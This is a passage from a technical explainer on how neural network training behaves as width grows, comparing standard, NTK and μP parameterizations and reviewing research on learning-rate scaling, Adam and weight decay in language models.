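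The units in the first hidden layer change even less, by only about $n^{-3/2}$, because each has a fixed number $d$ of inputs and so doesn't add up $n$ aligned changes. In an SP network with a single hidden layer, essentially all the learning at large width therefore happens in the output weights.

Yang and Hu extend the result to any number of hidden layers and any number of training steps that does not grow with width. To check the learning-rate limit, they trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and found that the largest usable learning rate fell as $1/n$ under SP and stayed constant under μP. They used squared loss and SGD, whereas language models use cross-entropy loss and usually the Adam optimizer, which change some of the exponents. The result also describes the infinite-width limit, and Yang and Hu acknowledge that ordinary SP networks of moderate width do learn features.

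### The μP correction

The problem with SP is that the output reacts too strongly to aligned changes in the features. Yang and Hu's remedy is to divide the output by $\sqrt n$ and raise the learning rate to order one:

$$f=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\,\phi(h_i),$$

where $v_i$ still starts at size $n^{-1/2}$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ now changes a hidden unit by

$$\Delta h_i=-\eta\,e\,\frac{v_i}{\sqrt n}\,\phi'(h_i)\sum_{j=1}^{n}z_j^2.$$

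The factor $v_i/\sqrt n$ has size $1/n$ and the sum has size $n$, so each hidden unit changes by order one at every width. These changes are still aligned with the output weights, but the resulting change in the output is now a sum of $n$ terms of size $1/n$, so it is also of order one. The updates to the output weights contribute a similar amount.

With this change alone, the first hidden layer's preactivations would change by only $1/n$, because the gradient that reaches the layer has size $1/n$ and each unit has only $d$ inputs. Yang and Hu therefore give the input weights a multiplier of $\sqrt n$ and divide their initial values by $\sqrt n$. The network computes the same function at initialization, but its input weights learn $n$ times faster, so the first hidden layer also changes by order one. They prove that μP is the only stable rule in the family, up to changes of notation, under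 which the contribution of every layer's weights neither vanishes nor blows up. This is why they call the update maximal.

With one hidden layer, the rule takes a simpler form. Take the two-layer network used above for NTK parameterization, with the factor $1/\sqrt n$ replaced by $1/n$:

$$f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\,\phi(u_i\cdot x).$$

The initial weights and the input are as before, and the learning rate is now $\eta n$. One step gives

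$$\Delta v_i=-\eta e\,\phi(h_i),\qquad \Delta h_i=-\eta e\,v_i\,\phi'(h_i).$$

Neither formula depends on the width anymore. To first order, the output changes by the same amount as it did under NTK parameterization, but a hidden unit changes $\sqrt n$ times as much. At width 10,000, a hidden unit changes by about 1 instead of 0.01.

The difference shows in the output from the second step onwards. For a linear network, where $\phi(h)=h$, we can follow the infinite-width limit by hand. Yang and Hu show that the weights always remain combinations of their initial values $v_i^0$ and $u_i^0$, with the same coefficients for every unit:

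$$v_i=A\,v_i^0+B\,u_i^0,\qquad u_i=C\,v_i^0+D\,u_i^0.$$

Averaging over infinitely many units gives an output of $f=AC+BD$ on the input $x=1$. Training starts at $A=D=1$ and $B=C=0$, so the initial output is zero. Suppose the target is one and $\eta=0.25$. The output is 0.5 after one step and about 0.773 after two. Kernel regression with the initial kernel, which equals 2, would halve the error at each step, giving outputs of 0.5 and 0.75. The μP network's output grows more on the second step because the first step raised its kernel to 2.125.

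Describing a nonlinear network takes more than four numbers, but the principle is similar. At large width, the units of a layer behave like independent draws from a common distribution throughout training. Yang and Hu find the limit by tracking how each training step changes that distribution. They automate this with a method called Tensor Programs, which also accounts for each hidden matrix appearing in both the forward pass and the gradient calculation. The amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so their direct comparisons with finite networks of width 1,024 and 4,096 cover only a few steps. Over those steps, the finite networks followed the predicted limit.

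### Feature learning or a kernel, but not both

For every rule in the family, a single exponent $r$ determines how much the last hidden layer changes during training. The change has size $n^{-r}$, with

$$r=\min(a_{\text{out}}+b_{\text{out}},\;2a_{\text{out}}+c)+c-1+\min_{l}\big[\,2a_l+\mathbb{1}(l=1)\,\big].$$

The minimum over $l$ runs over all weight matrices except the output weights. The formula's first term gives the size of the output weights, either initial or acquired in training, because the gradient passes through them to reach the hidden layers. The terms $c+2a_l$ give the effective learning rate. The $-1$ comes from adding $n$ aligned changes, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}(l=1)$ cancels it for the input weights, which have only $d$ inputs per unit. For NTK parameterization the formula gives $r=\tfrac12+0-1+1=\tfrac12$. For μP it gives $r=1+0-1+0=0$.

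Yang and Hu's main theorem, the dynamical dichotomy, applies to rules that are stable and nontrivial. A rule is stable if the hidden units start at order one and neither they nor the output blow up with width during training. It is nontrivial if the output changes during training in the infinite-width limit. Every such rule falls into exactly one of two classes:

- If $r=0$, the features of the last hidden layer change by order one, and so does its feature kernel.
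- If $r>0$, the output follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel.

The theorem rules out every other possibility for the whole family. This is not obvious, because one could imagine an infinitely wide network whose features stay fixed while its output follows a more complicated equation, such as one with a quadratic correction to the kernel.

The theorem holds for fully connected networks trained by SGD, with tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU as the activation function. Yang and Hu expect it to hold for other nonlinear activation functions, but it fails for linear ones. For example, in a linear network with one hidden layer where only the input weights learn, the features can change while the kernel stays fixed.

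Yang and Hu's theorem also requires the number of training steps to stay fixed as the width grows. It therefore doesn't cover a toy model they mention, in which a large learning rate takes a network out of the kernel regime after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the width. A scaling rule counts as feature-learning if some choice of data, loss and learning rate makes the features change by order one. Even under μP, then, a particular network can be nearly lazy if its richness is low.

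At finite width, the division between lazy and feature-learning training is less sharp than at infinite width. If we put a factor of $n^{-3/4}$ in front of the two-layer sum and use a learning rate of order $\sqrt n$, then $r=\tfrac14$ and the infinite-width limit is a kernel method. But a hidden unit still changes by about 0.25 at width 256 and by about 0.09 at width 16,384. So a network with a lazy limit can still change its features considerably at the widths people train.

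### Why a feature-learning limit starts from zero

Yang and Hu also prove that under any stable, nontrivial rule with $r=0$, the network's initial output goes to zero as the width grows. Training moves each feature in a direction that depends on its own output weight, so the resulting changes in the output are again aligned, and their sum is proportional to $n$ times the size of the output weights. If the features change by order one, the output stays bounded only if the output weights are no larger than order $1/n$. At initialization, the features are independent of these weights, so the terms in the output have random signs and their sum is at most of order $\sqrt n\cdot 1/n=n^{-1/2}$, which vanishes.

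Zero initial output is necessary for a feature-learning limit, but it doesn't guarantee one. If we subtract a frozen copy of the initial network from a wide network in NTK parameterization, the output starts at zero, but the gradients don't change and the network stays lazy.

In a feature-learning limit, the trained output also becomes deterministic. Two very wide μP networks with different random initial weights, trained on the same examples in the same order, should therefore learn nearly the same function. Under NTK parameterization, the random initial function does not vanish with width, and part of it can remain in the trained network's predictions on new inputs.

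### Widening under the NTK rule lowers richness

NTK parameterization corresponds to a richness of $\gamma_0=n^{-1/2}$, so a network trained under this rule is a μP network whose richness falls as it widens. Increasing the width from 256 to 16,384, a factor of 64, divides the richness by eight.

At any given width $n$, the NTK and μP rules correspond exactly. Atanasov and colleagues write both rules for deep networks so that they share all initial weights and hidden-layer multipliers, and differ only in the output multiplier and one overall learning rate. If the NTK network has learning rate $\eta$, the matching μP network has richness $\gamma_0 = n^{-1/2}$ and learning rate $n\cdot(\gamma_0^2\eta) = \eta$. The two networks then have the same weights at every step.

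Researchers often want to use a stronger version of this correspondence. Training networks of width 16,384 takes a lot of compute, so they keep the width at, say, 256, lower the richness by a factor of eight, and use the result to estimate what widening would have done. This works only approximately, and only under several conditions.

The narrow network has to be wide enough that widening it further under μP, at fixed richness, would change little. Otherwise its behaviour reflects its small size as well as its richness. For example, the initial kernel of a two-layer network is an average over units, so it varies between random initializations by roughly one part in 16 at width 256 and one part in 128 at width 16,384. A narrow lazy network can have features as fixed as a wide one's and still fit its data with a noisier kernel.

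The initial output should be zero in both networks. Otherwise, it stays at order one when we widen the network under NTK parameterization, but grows when we lower the richness $\gamma_0$ at a fixed width. At width 256, the initial output grows from about 1 to about 8 when $\gamma_0$ falls from 1/16 to 1/128.

The learning rate also has to follow the richness, falling as $\gamma_0^2$ relative to μP's own learning rate, for the reason given above.

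The correspondence is specific to NTK parameterization and only partly carries over to SP with a learning rate of order $1/n$, because SP slows the input weights by a further factor of $n$. The hidden layers after the first still become lazy at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, but the first one freezes much sooner than one would expect from lowering the richness. Under μP, widening the network leaves the richness unchanged, so an experiment that lowers $\gamma_0$ does not show the effect of width. The networks being compared must also train for the same number of steps on the same amount of data.

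Geiger and colleagues found that kernel changes at many widths fall on a single curve. Within the limits above, this supports using richness as a stand-in for width, at least on small image datasets. It doesn't show that the same holds for a transformer's circuits.

### Word embeddings at infinite width

Lazy training is a serious handicap when the goal is to learn good features. Linear transfer, a common procedure, trains a network on one task, then discards its output weights and trains new ones on another task while the features stay fixed. The result depends on the features only through their feature kernel. Yang and Hu point out that in a kernel limit, training on the first task leaves this kernel unchanged, so it doesn't help with the second. They prove that it doesn't help even if the whole network is fine-tuned on the second task with a new output layer.

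They demonstrated the difference with Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector, or embedding, for each word from the words around it. Their version was a linear network with one hidden layer. It took the average of the words in a small window around a missing word and computed a score for each word in the vocabulary. Each training step used either the missing word or, much more often, a random other word, and trained the network to tell them apart. They used the hidden-layer activations for a single word as its embedding.

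Yang and Hu tested the trained embeddings on analogies such as "what is to queen as man is to woman?" They computed the embedding of "man" minus that of "woman" plus that of "queen", and chose the word whose embedding had the largest inner product with the result. They counted an answer as correct only if it was exactly the expected word, here "king". They trained on two sets of Wikipedia text, text8 (71,291 different words) and the larger fil9 (142,276).

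| Network | Accuracy, text8 | Accuracy, fil9 |
|---|---|---|
| NTK, infinite width | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| μP, width 256 | 41.58% | 54.24% |
| μP, width 1,024 | 42.56% | 55.69% |
| μP, infinite width | 43.31% | 56.45% |

The score of zero follows from the theory. In the NTK limit, the embeddings stay at their random initial values, so the network in effect picks a word at random from the whole vocabulary. The network can still improve on the training task, so the training loss alone is not enough to tell that the embeddings are useless.

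Yang and Hu could train the infinitely wide μP network exactly, because it is linear. As in the example with four coefficients, the limit is equivalent to a finite linear network whose width is the number of inputs plus the number of outputs. The finite μP networks scored below the limit but got closer to it as width grew, and the network with width 256 was already within about two percentage points of it on both datasets.

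This is strong evidence that the choice of limit matters for learned representations, but weaker evidence about circuits. A linear network with one hidden layer has no attention heads and no steps that build on one another, and analogy accuracy measures the geometry of the embeddings, which is only one part of a computation. The comparison also uses an infinitely wide NTK network, whereas a finite one would have learned its embeddings to some extent.

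### The same rule in terms of matrix size

The exponents of μP look arbitrary when listed layer by layer. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, found a simpler way to state them. They use the spectral norm of a matrix, written $\|W\|_*$, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Their condition is that in every layer, the initial weights and each update should satisfy

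$$\|W\|_*\sim\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}},\qquad \|\Delta W\|_*\sim\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}},$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer, and $\sim$ means equal up to a factor that does not depend on width.

The square root comes from the lengths of the vectors. A vector of $n$ activations of order one has length about $\sqrt n$, so a matrix that turns $n_{\text{in}}$ such activations into $n_{\text{out}}$ preactivations of order one has to change the length from about $\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$ to about $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}}$. An update has to do the same to change the preactivations by order one. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, so the argument also requires that the activations get stretched by about this much. This holds for SGD on a single example, because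 the update is the outer product of a gradient vector and the incoming activations, so it stretches those activations by its full spectral norm.

In an $n\times n$ matrix, random initial entries of size $n^{-1/2}$ give a spectral norm of order one, because their effects on any vector mostly cancel. An aligned update reaches the same norm with entries of size $1/n$, which is why the features in the earlier example changed substantially although each weight moved by only one percent.

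The condition also shows where the other rules go wrong. Under SP, the output weights form a matrix with $n$ inputs and one output, and their initial spectral norm is about 1 instead of $n^{-1/2}$. Once training aligns the features with these weights, the output grows too large unless the learning rate falls with width. NTK parameterization has the same oversized output weights, and its hidden layers have a learning rate of $1/n$, so the spectral norm of each hidden update shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. Initial weights of the right spectral norm and a learning rate of order $n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}$ for each layer are enough to recover μP. The same formula covers input, hidden and output weights, including layers of unequal width.

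Yang and colleagues derive the condition for SGD with elementary algebra, but they have to assume that different contributions to an update do not cancel exactly and that the batch size stays fixed as the width grows. The batch size matters because an update from a large batch averages many aligned pieces and could in principle lose its alignment with any one of them. They tested this possibility on CIFAR-10 with networks of width 300. Even for large batches, the effective number of independent directions in an update stayed below 10, out of a possible 300, and the alignment with incoming activations did not fall much. They also trained networks of different widths and compared the final weights with the initial ones. Under μP, the relative change in the features and in the spectral norm stayed about constant as the width grew, while under NTK parameterization both shrank.

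### Adding depth

Large models are usually deeper as well as wider, and a network can become lazy through depth even if μP takes care of its width. Dey and colleagues proposed CompleteP in 2025, a scaling rule meant to prevent this in transformers. *MuCon* (Yi, 2026) summarizes the argument. Each of a transformer's $L$ blocks adds its output to the residual stream with a multiplier of $L^{-\alpha}$. An exponent of $\alpha=\tfrac12$ is enough to keep the initial activations from blowing up. In a block with two weight matrices, training changes each matrix by order $L^{\alpha-1}$. The part of the block's change that is linear in these updates has size $L^{-1}$, and the part that multiplies the two updates together has size $L^{\alpha-2}$. The ratio of the second part to the first is $L^{\alpha-1}$. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, this ratio falls from 1/2 at 4 blocks to 1/8 at 64, so each block behaves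 increasingly like its linear approximation. CompleteP sets $\alpha=1$, which keeps the ratio constant. When a series of models grows in both width and depth, μP alone therefore does not guarantee that the deeper models learn features in the same way as the shallower ones.

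## Whether practical training follows the predicted limits

The argument that wide SP networks become lazy depends on the learning rate. Above order $1/n$, the output should diverge as the network widens, and at $1/n$ the features hardly change. But engineers usually choose the learning rate by trying several at each model size and keeping the one that gives the lowest loss, and the best value often falls more slowly than $1/n$.

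### Learning rates that should be too large

Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, measured how the best learning rate changes with width $n$ in fully connected networks and GPT-style language models. It commonly fell roughly as $n^{-1/2}$. When the width grows from 256 to 4,096, a factor of 16, a $1/n$ rule divides the learning rate by 16, while an $n^{-1/2}$ rule divides it by only 4. The learning rates that OpenAI published for its GPT-3 models fall with an exponent of about −0.65, which would divide the rate by about 6 over the same range. Those models also differ in depth and batch size, so they are weaker evidence.

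One possible explanation is the catapult effect. In a network of finite width, a learning rate that is somewhat too large can make the loss rise for a few steps, until the weights reach a region where the loss curves less sharply and the same rate is stable. Haas and colleagues analyzed this in a two-layer linear network under SP with squared error. With learning rates above order $1/n$, both the loss and its curvature generally increased early in training. In simulations, the largest stable rate still fell as $1/n$.

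Another possibility is that the derivation assumes too much alignment between each layer's weight changes and the activations they multiply. If training destroyed this alignment, the combined effect of the weight changes would be $\sqrt n$ times smaller, and the network would tolerate a learning rate $\sqrt n$ times larger. Katie Everett and co-authors raised this possibility in 2024, after experiments with transformers under several scaling rules. It could explain the gap only if alignment fell more in wider networks. Haas and colleagues measured the alignment in a transformer and found that it declined somewhat during training but barely depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches.

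### Why cross-entropy tolerates growing logits

They attribute this to the loss function. When the SP network with two hidden layers from the previous section is trained by SGD with a learning rate of $\eta n^{-\alpha}$, one step on the output weights changes the logits by order $n^{1-\alpha}$, which grows with width whenever $\alpha<1$. The rest of training then depends on how the loss responds to large logits.

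Under squared error, the gradient for every weight contains the factor $f-y$. If the logits have grown to order $n^{1-\alpha}$, so has this factor, and the next step grows in proportion. That step makes the logits larger still, and training diverges.

Classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy instead. The softmax function first turns the logits $f_k$ into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability:

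$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial f_k}=p_k-y_k,$$

where $y_k$ is one for the correct answer and zero for the others. The factor $p_k-y_k$ takes the place of $f-y$ and always lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a network with two possible answers favours the wrong one by a logit difference of 3. The error on each logit is about 0.95 in size. If the difference grows to 12, the error is still less than 1. Under squared error with a target difference of −1, it would have grown from 4 to 13.

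With a bounded error, the previous section's calculation of the hidden-layer change still applies at these larger rates. A unit in the second hidden layer sums $n$ aligned weight changes, each of size $n^{-\alpha}\cdot n^{-1/2}$, so it changes by order $n^{1/2-\alpha}$. At $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the change does not depend on width. A unit in the first hidden layer has a fixed number of inputs and changes by only $n^{-1/2-\alpha}$.

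Beyond this point, the hidden layers limit the learning rate. If $\alpha$ is less than $\tfrac12$, their activations grow with width. The output weights also change by more than their initial size of $n^{-1/2}$, which increases the gradient reaching the hidden layers. Larger activations then lead to larger gradients, which increase the activations further.

| Learning rate $\eta n^{-\alpha}$, cross-entropy | Logits | Change in later hidden layers | Change in first hidden layer |
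|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha\ge 1$ | bounded | at most $n^{-1/2}$ | at most $n^{-1/2}$ |
| $\tfrac12\le\alpha<1$ | grow as $n^{1-\alpha}$ | $n^{1/2-\alpha}$ | $n^{-1/2-\alpha}$ |
| $\alpha<\tfrac12$ | blow up | blows up | training diverges |

Haas and colleagues call the middle range controlled divergence. This range does not exist under squared error, where every learning rate with $\alpha<1$ is unstable. Their result covers fully connected networks with at least two hidden layers and a smooth approximation of ReLU, trained for a number of steps that stays fixed as the width grows. For $\alpha<\tfrac12$, they give scaling arguments rather than a full proof. A network with a single hidden layer has no matrix between two wide layers, so it can tolerate a learning rate that does not shrink with width.

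Ignoring constants, the exponents give the following changes when a network widens from 256 to 4,096 units. The factor of 64 comes from the previous section's more precise rate for the first hidden layer, $n^{-3/2}$.

| | Rate of order $n^{-1/2}$, cross-entropy | Rate of order $1/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 4 times smaller | 16 times smaller |
| Change in the logits | 4 times larger | the same |
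| Change in later hidden layers | the same | 4 times smaller |
| Change in the first hidden layer | 16 times smaller | 64 times smaller |

An SP network can therefore learn features at infinite width, but its logits become infinite, its probabilities go to zero or one, and a single step is enough to memorize a training example. The NTK also diverges, so the usual kernel description does not apply. Haas and colleagues suggest that the growing logits may partly explain why networks trained under SP are often overconfident.

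Bounded outputs alone do not prevent the best learning rate from falling as $1/n$. That scaling returned in a control experiment where Haas and colleagues applied squared error to the softmax probabilities. The gradient of this loss includes the slope of the softmax, which approaches zero when the logits are far apart, so networks with large logits stopped learning. In cross-entropy, the logarithm cancels this factor.

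### What trained networks did

Haas and colleagues tested these exponents with SGD on fully connected networks up to width 16,384. Under squared error, both the best and the largest stable learning rate fell as $1/n$, and the loss did not improve steadily with width. Under cross-entropy, learning rates for deep networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 followed $n^{-1/2}$. For networks with only three or four layers on MNIST, the largest stable rate hardly fell with width, apparently because training could still stabilize one or two hidden layers that had grown too large. The predicted limit became increasingly clear from six layers on.

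The theory predicts the largest stable learning rate, but the best rate could in principle be much lower. Haas and colleagues argue that the best rate stays close to the limit because the hidden layers keep learning features only there. Linear networks support this argument. They gain little from feature learning because they can only learn a linear function, however their features change. On MNIST, their best learning rate fell roughly as $1/n$, even though much larger rates were stable.

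The loss function should also matter less under μP, where the logits don't grow. In eight-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the gap in training accuracy between cross-entropy and squared error was smaller under μP than under SP.

As networks widen, their first hidden layer changes less during training, which can hurt performance. Haas and colleagues built a task with 100-dimensional inputs in which the correct answer depended on only two dimensions, so the first layer had to learn to pick them out. At large width, only networks with a single hidden layer trained with cross-entropy loss generalized well. Networks with two hidden layers needed a learning rate of order $n^{-1/2}$ to stay stable, and they generalized worse as they widened because their first layer learned less.

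To see which layers were learning, Haas and colleagues separated two causes of change. Let $x_t$ be the activations that enter a layer at step $t$, and $W_0$ and $x_0$ the initial weights and activations. The change in the layer's preactivations since initialization is

$$\Delta h_t=(W_t-W_0)\,x_t+W_0\,(x_t-x_0).$$

The term with $W_t-W_0$ is the effect of the layer's own training, and the other term is the change the layer inherits from earlier layers. Measuring them separately is called a refined coordinate check. An ordinary coordinate check measures only the size of the activations or their total change, so it can miss a layer that has nearly stopped learning. In a GPT trained with Adam, for example, the total change in the last normalization layer looked independent of width, but the contribution of that layer's own weights was vanishing.

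In a three-layer network trained at $n^{-1/2}$, the refined check gave the predicted exponents at widths of 512 or less. The total change in activations matched them only at widths of about 4,000 and above, because narrow networks still learn a lot in their first layer, which affects every later layer.

Some predicted limits appear only at widths far beyond those of any network that people train. If the learning rate does not fall with width $n$, the hidden-layer change in a three-layer network should eventually grow in proportion to $n$. Up to width 16,384, it grew only about as fast as $\sqrt n$. The initial output weights were still much larger than the changes to them, so the gradients hadn't yet started to grow. Haas and colleagues extrapolate that the predicted exponent would appear at a width of around 40 million.

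### Adam needs its own calculation

Language models are usually trained with Adam rather than SGD. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a weight moves by about the learning rate at each step whether its gradient is large or small. This removes the factor of $n^{-1/2}$ that made the hidden weights move so little under SGD.

Under Adam with a learning rate of $\eta/n$, each weight changes by about $1/n$. A hidden unit adds up $n$ of these changes, which still line up with the incoming activations because Adam keeps the sign of the gradient, so the unit changes by order one. A rate of $1/n$, which makes an SP network lazy under SGD, therefore gives full feature learning in the later hidden layers under Adam.

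The first hidden layer still falls behind because its units have a fixed number of inputs, so they change by only $1/n$. The logits also grow. The initial output weights have size $n^{-1/2}$, and once the changes in the features align with them, the sum over $n$ units is of order $\sqrt n$. Widening an Adam network from 256 to 4,096 at a rate of $1/n$ therefore has the effects listed in the $n^{-1/2}$ column of the table above. Keeping the logits bounded would require the learning rate to fall as $n^{-3/2}$, which would make the hidden layers lazy. Haas and colleagues place controlled divergence for Adam at $1\le\alpha<\tfrac32$ under cross-entropy, but they only outline the proof.

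Language models usually have many more logits than hidden units, so the growth of the logits may not appear at ordinary widths. If the initial output matrix has $V$ rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, it can enlarge the typical entry of a vector by a factor of at most about $1+\sqrt{n/V}$. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this factor is 1.07 at width 256 and 1.29 at width 4,096. Its growth approaches the predicted $\sqrt n$ only when the width is much larger than the vocabulary. In the GPT models that Haas and colleagues trained at a learning rate of $1/n$, the change in the logits did not grow with width.

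This also helps explain a disagreement about which scaling rule works best. Everett and co-authors recommended initializing a network as in SP and giving each layer its μP learning rate, and found that the best learning rate then transferred well between transformers of different widths. Haas and colleagues got approximate transfer in their GPT models, but on image data with few classes the best rate fell with width, as one would expect if the logits were growing. They also questioned the earlier evidence for weak alignment, because Everett and co-authors had compared the activations with each layer's full weights. In a wide network, the random initial weights make up most of the full weights, which hides the alignment of the updates.

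### GPT models up to 1.4 billion parameters

The GPT experiments by Haas and colleagues are useful because they hold depth fixed at six blocks. The models had widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096, which gave 30 million, 167 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each head had 32 dimensions, so the number of heads grew from 8 to 128 with width. All the models trained on the same number of tokens.

With SGD, both the largest stable learning rate and the best learning rate scaled as $n^{-1/2}$. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each step, allowed larger learning rates but didn't seem to change the exponent.

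With AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, the result depended on whether LayerNorm's gains were trained. LayerNorm rescales each token's vector to a standard size, then multiplies each entry by a number called its gain. When the gains were trained, the best learning rate fell roughly as $n^{-1/2}$. When Haas and colleagues froze them at their initial values, the exponent moved towards the $-1$ that the Adam calculation predicts for hidden layers.

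Their explanation is that a gain acts on a single number and so behaves like an input weight. At a learning rate of $1/n$, the gains and the token embeddings learn less and less as the model widens. A higher rate reduces this decline, and the normalization helps the other layers tolerate the higher rate. The explanation is plausible, but the AdamW results come from one random seed at each of three widths. Without additional normalization inside the attention heads, the largest stable rate fell even faster than $1/n$, and Haas and colleagues consider that case inconclusive.

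### μP over a full training run

μP is meant to avoid these imbalances between layers, but its derivation describes a number of steps that stays fixed as the width grows. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, examined what happens over the course of a long training run. They trained language models with the LLaMA architecture using AdamW, including models of width 2,048 with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Like Everett and co-authors, they kept standard initialization and adopted only μP's learning rates, so their results concern those rates rather than the complete rule.

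Let $X$ be a layer's inputs for a whole batch and $Y=WX$ its outputs. The relative change in the outputs from one step is

$$\frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|Y\|}=\frac{\alpha_{\Delta W}}{\alpha_W}\cdot\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|},\qquad \alpha_{\Delta W}=\frac{\|\Delta W\,X\|}{\|\Delta W\|\,\|X\|},\qquad \alpha_W=\frac{\|WX\|}{\|W\|\,\|X\|}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The two alignments measure how strongly the update and the weights act on the inputs, relative to the size of each. μP assumes that $\alpha_{\Delta W}$ doesn't depend on width and that $\alpha_W$ falls as $n^{-1/2}$, as it does for random weights. The ratio $\alpha_{\Delta W}/\alpha_W$ should then grow as $\sqrt n$, and wider layers should receive proportionally smaller updates to compensate.

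Kosson and colleagues found that this was true only very early in training. In a representative layer, the ratio soon fell to about one at both width 128 and width 2,048. From then on, a wide layer needed relative weight updates as large as a narrow one's to change its outputs at the same rate. The smaller updates that μP prescribes made the wide layer's representations change too slowly.

They attribute the loss of alignment mainly to the batch size. An update averages the gradients from $B$ tokens, so its effect on each token combines a fully aligned contribution from that token with interference from the other $B-1$. If the gradients are unrelated, the interference from each other token is weaker than the aligned contribution by a factor of $\sqrt n$, but the combined interference is about $\sqrt{B/n}$ times as strong. With the batches of 1,048,576 tokens in these experiments, this ratio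 is about 23 at width $n = 2{,}048$. The update then acts on the token much as a random matrix would, and $\alpha_{\Delta W}$ falls as $n^{-1/2}$.

Early in training, the gradients from different tokens are similar and reinforce one another, so μP's assumption holds for a while. As the initial weights fade, the weight matrix becomes mostly a sum of recent updates, and $\alpha_W$ can approach $\alpha_{\Delta W}$. Yang and colleagues found little loss of alignment at large batch sizes, but they tested small networks on CIFAR-10.

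### Two measurements that seem to disagree

Haas and colleagues found that alignment barely depends on width, while Kosson and colleagues found that it soon comes to depend on width. They measured alignment differently. Haas and colleagues looked at the total weight change since initialization and divided by the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Kosson and colleagues looked at single updates and divided by the Frobenius norm.

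The choice of norm alone can produce the disagreement. Suppose an update stretches vectors by a factor $s$ in each of $r$ orthogonal directions and maps the others to zero, and all the inputs lie within those $r$ directions. Its spectral norm is $s$, so alignment relative to that norm is one. Its Frobenius norm is $s\sqrt r$, so alignment relative to that norm is $1/\sqrt r$. If wider layers spread their updates over more directions, the Frobenius alignment falls with width while the spectral alignment stays at one.

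The training conditions differed too. Haas and colleagues used batches of about 131,000 tokens, an eighth of the size, and measured the alignment over about 2,000 batches. The total change since initialization also includes the early, well-aligned updates. It is not known how much each of these differences contributes.

The Frobenius and spectral measures are useful for different purposes. Adam sets the size of each entry's change, and therefore the Frobenius norm of the update, so the Frobenius measure shows directly how much a given Adam learning rate changes the features. The spectral measure shows whether an update acts on real inputs about as strongly as it could, which Haas and colleagues needed to know to test whether the predicted correlations form. Their results support the theory's account of where alignment comes from, but they don't guarantee that μP's learning rates remain suitable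 throughout a long training run.

### Weight decay takes over

Learning rates still transfer well under μP in practice, and Kosson and colleagues attribute much of this to weight decay. In the common version of AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient, and then adds an update of about $\eta$ per weight. If successive updates are unrelated, each one adds about $\eta^2$ to a weight's mean square, $\rho^2$, while decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\rho^2$. The two balance when

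$$\rho\approx\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}},\qquad \frac{\eta}{\rho}\approx\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

After enough training, the initial weights therefore no longer matter. The size of the weights depends on the ratio of learning rate to weight decay, and the size of the updates relative to the weights depends on the product of learning rate and weight decay.

When a model gets 16 times wider, μP divides the hidden layers' learning rate $\eta$ by 16. With standard weight decay, $\lambda$ stays the same and the relative updates end up 4 times smaller, exactly as μP prescribes. With independent weight decay, $\lambda$ rises by a factor of 16, so the product $\eta\lambda$ stays constant and the relative updates eventually become as large as in the narrow model. Although this undoes μP's scaling, independent decay kept the rate of feature change similar across widths and the best learning rate stable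 in the LLaMA models, while standard decay did neither.

μP then mainly makes the early steps smaller. The relative updates in the wide model start out 16 times smaller than they would be without μP's scaling and gradually catch up, much like a learning-rate warmup, the usual practice of starting training with small steps. To test this, Kosson and colleagues removed μP's scaling and used stronger warmup instead. A linear warmup over half of training did not work as well. An exponential warmup that began at one sixteenth of the normal rate gave good transfer in some settings, though it could need tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. In ResNets, they found no need for the additional warmup.

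Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, arrived at a different rule by trying to keep the size of a layer's output relative to its input constant across widths. In LLaMA-style models trained with AdamW, they observed that the largest singular values of the weight matrices, the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors in its strongest directions, grew roughly as $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}\cdot n^{0.75}$. To cancel the growth with width while the learning rate falls as $1/n$, $\lambda$ has to grow as $\sqrt n$. The rules compare as follows for a model that widens by a factor of 16, using the balance above:

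| Decay coefficient | $\lambda$ | Weight size late in training | Relative updates late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | unchanged | 4 times smaller | 4 times smaller |
| Grows as $\sqrt n$ | 4 times larger | 8 times smaller | 2 times smaller |
| Grows as $n$ (independent) | 16 times larger | 16 times smaller | unchanged |

With the $\sqrt n$ rule, the best learning rate and weight decay carried over from width 256 to width 2,048. Fan and colleagues saw the same scaling in a two-layer network given random inputs and gradients, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the structure of language. But the exponent is an empirical fit for one architecture with a fixed number of heads. They also found that many pairs of learning rate and decay reach almost the same final loss, so a low loss is little help in choosing between the $\sqrt n$ rule and independent decay.

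Knowing that models were "trained with μP" is therefore not enough when comparing features across widths. Two pairs of narrow and wide models could both use μP's learning rates, but if one pair used standard weight decay and the other used independent weight decay, the wide models' representations could change by different amounts late in training. A wide model with standard decay is not lazy, since its features change substantially early on, but they may change less than the narrow model's features later in training.

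### When standard parameterization does go lazy

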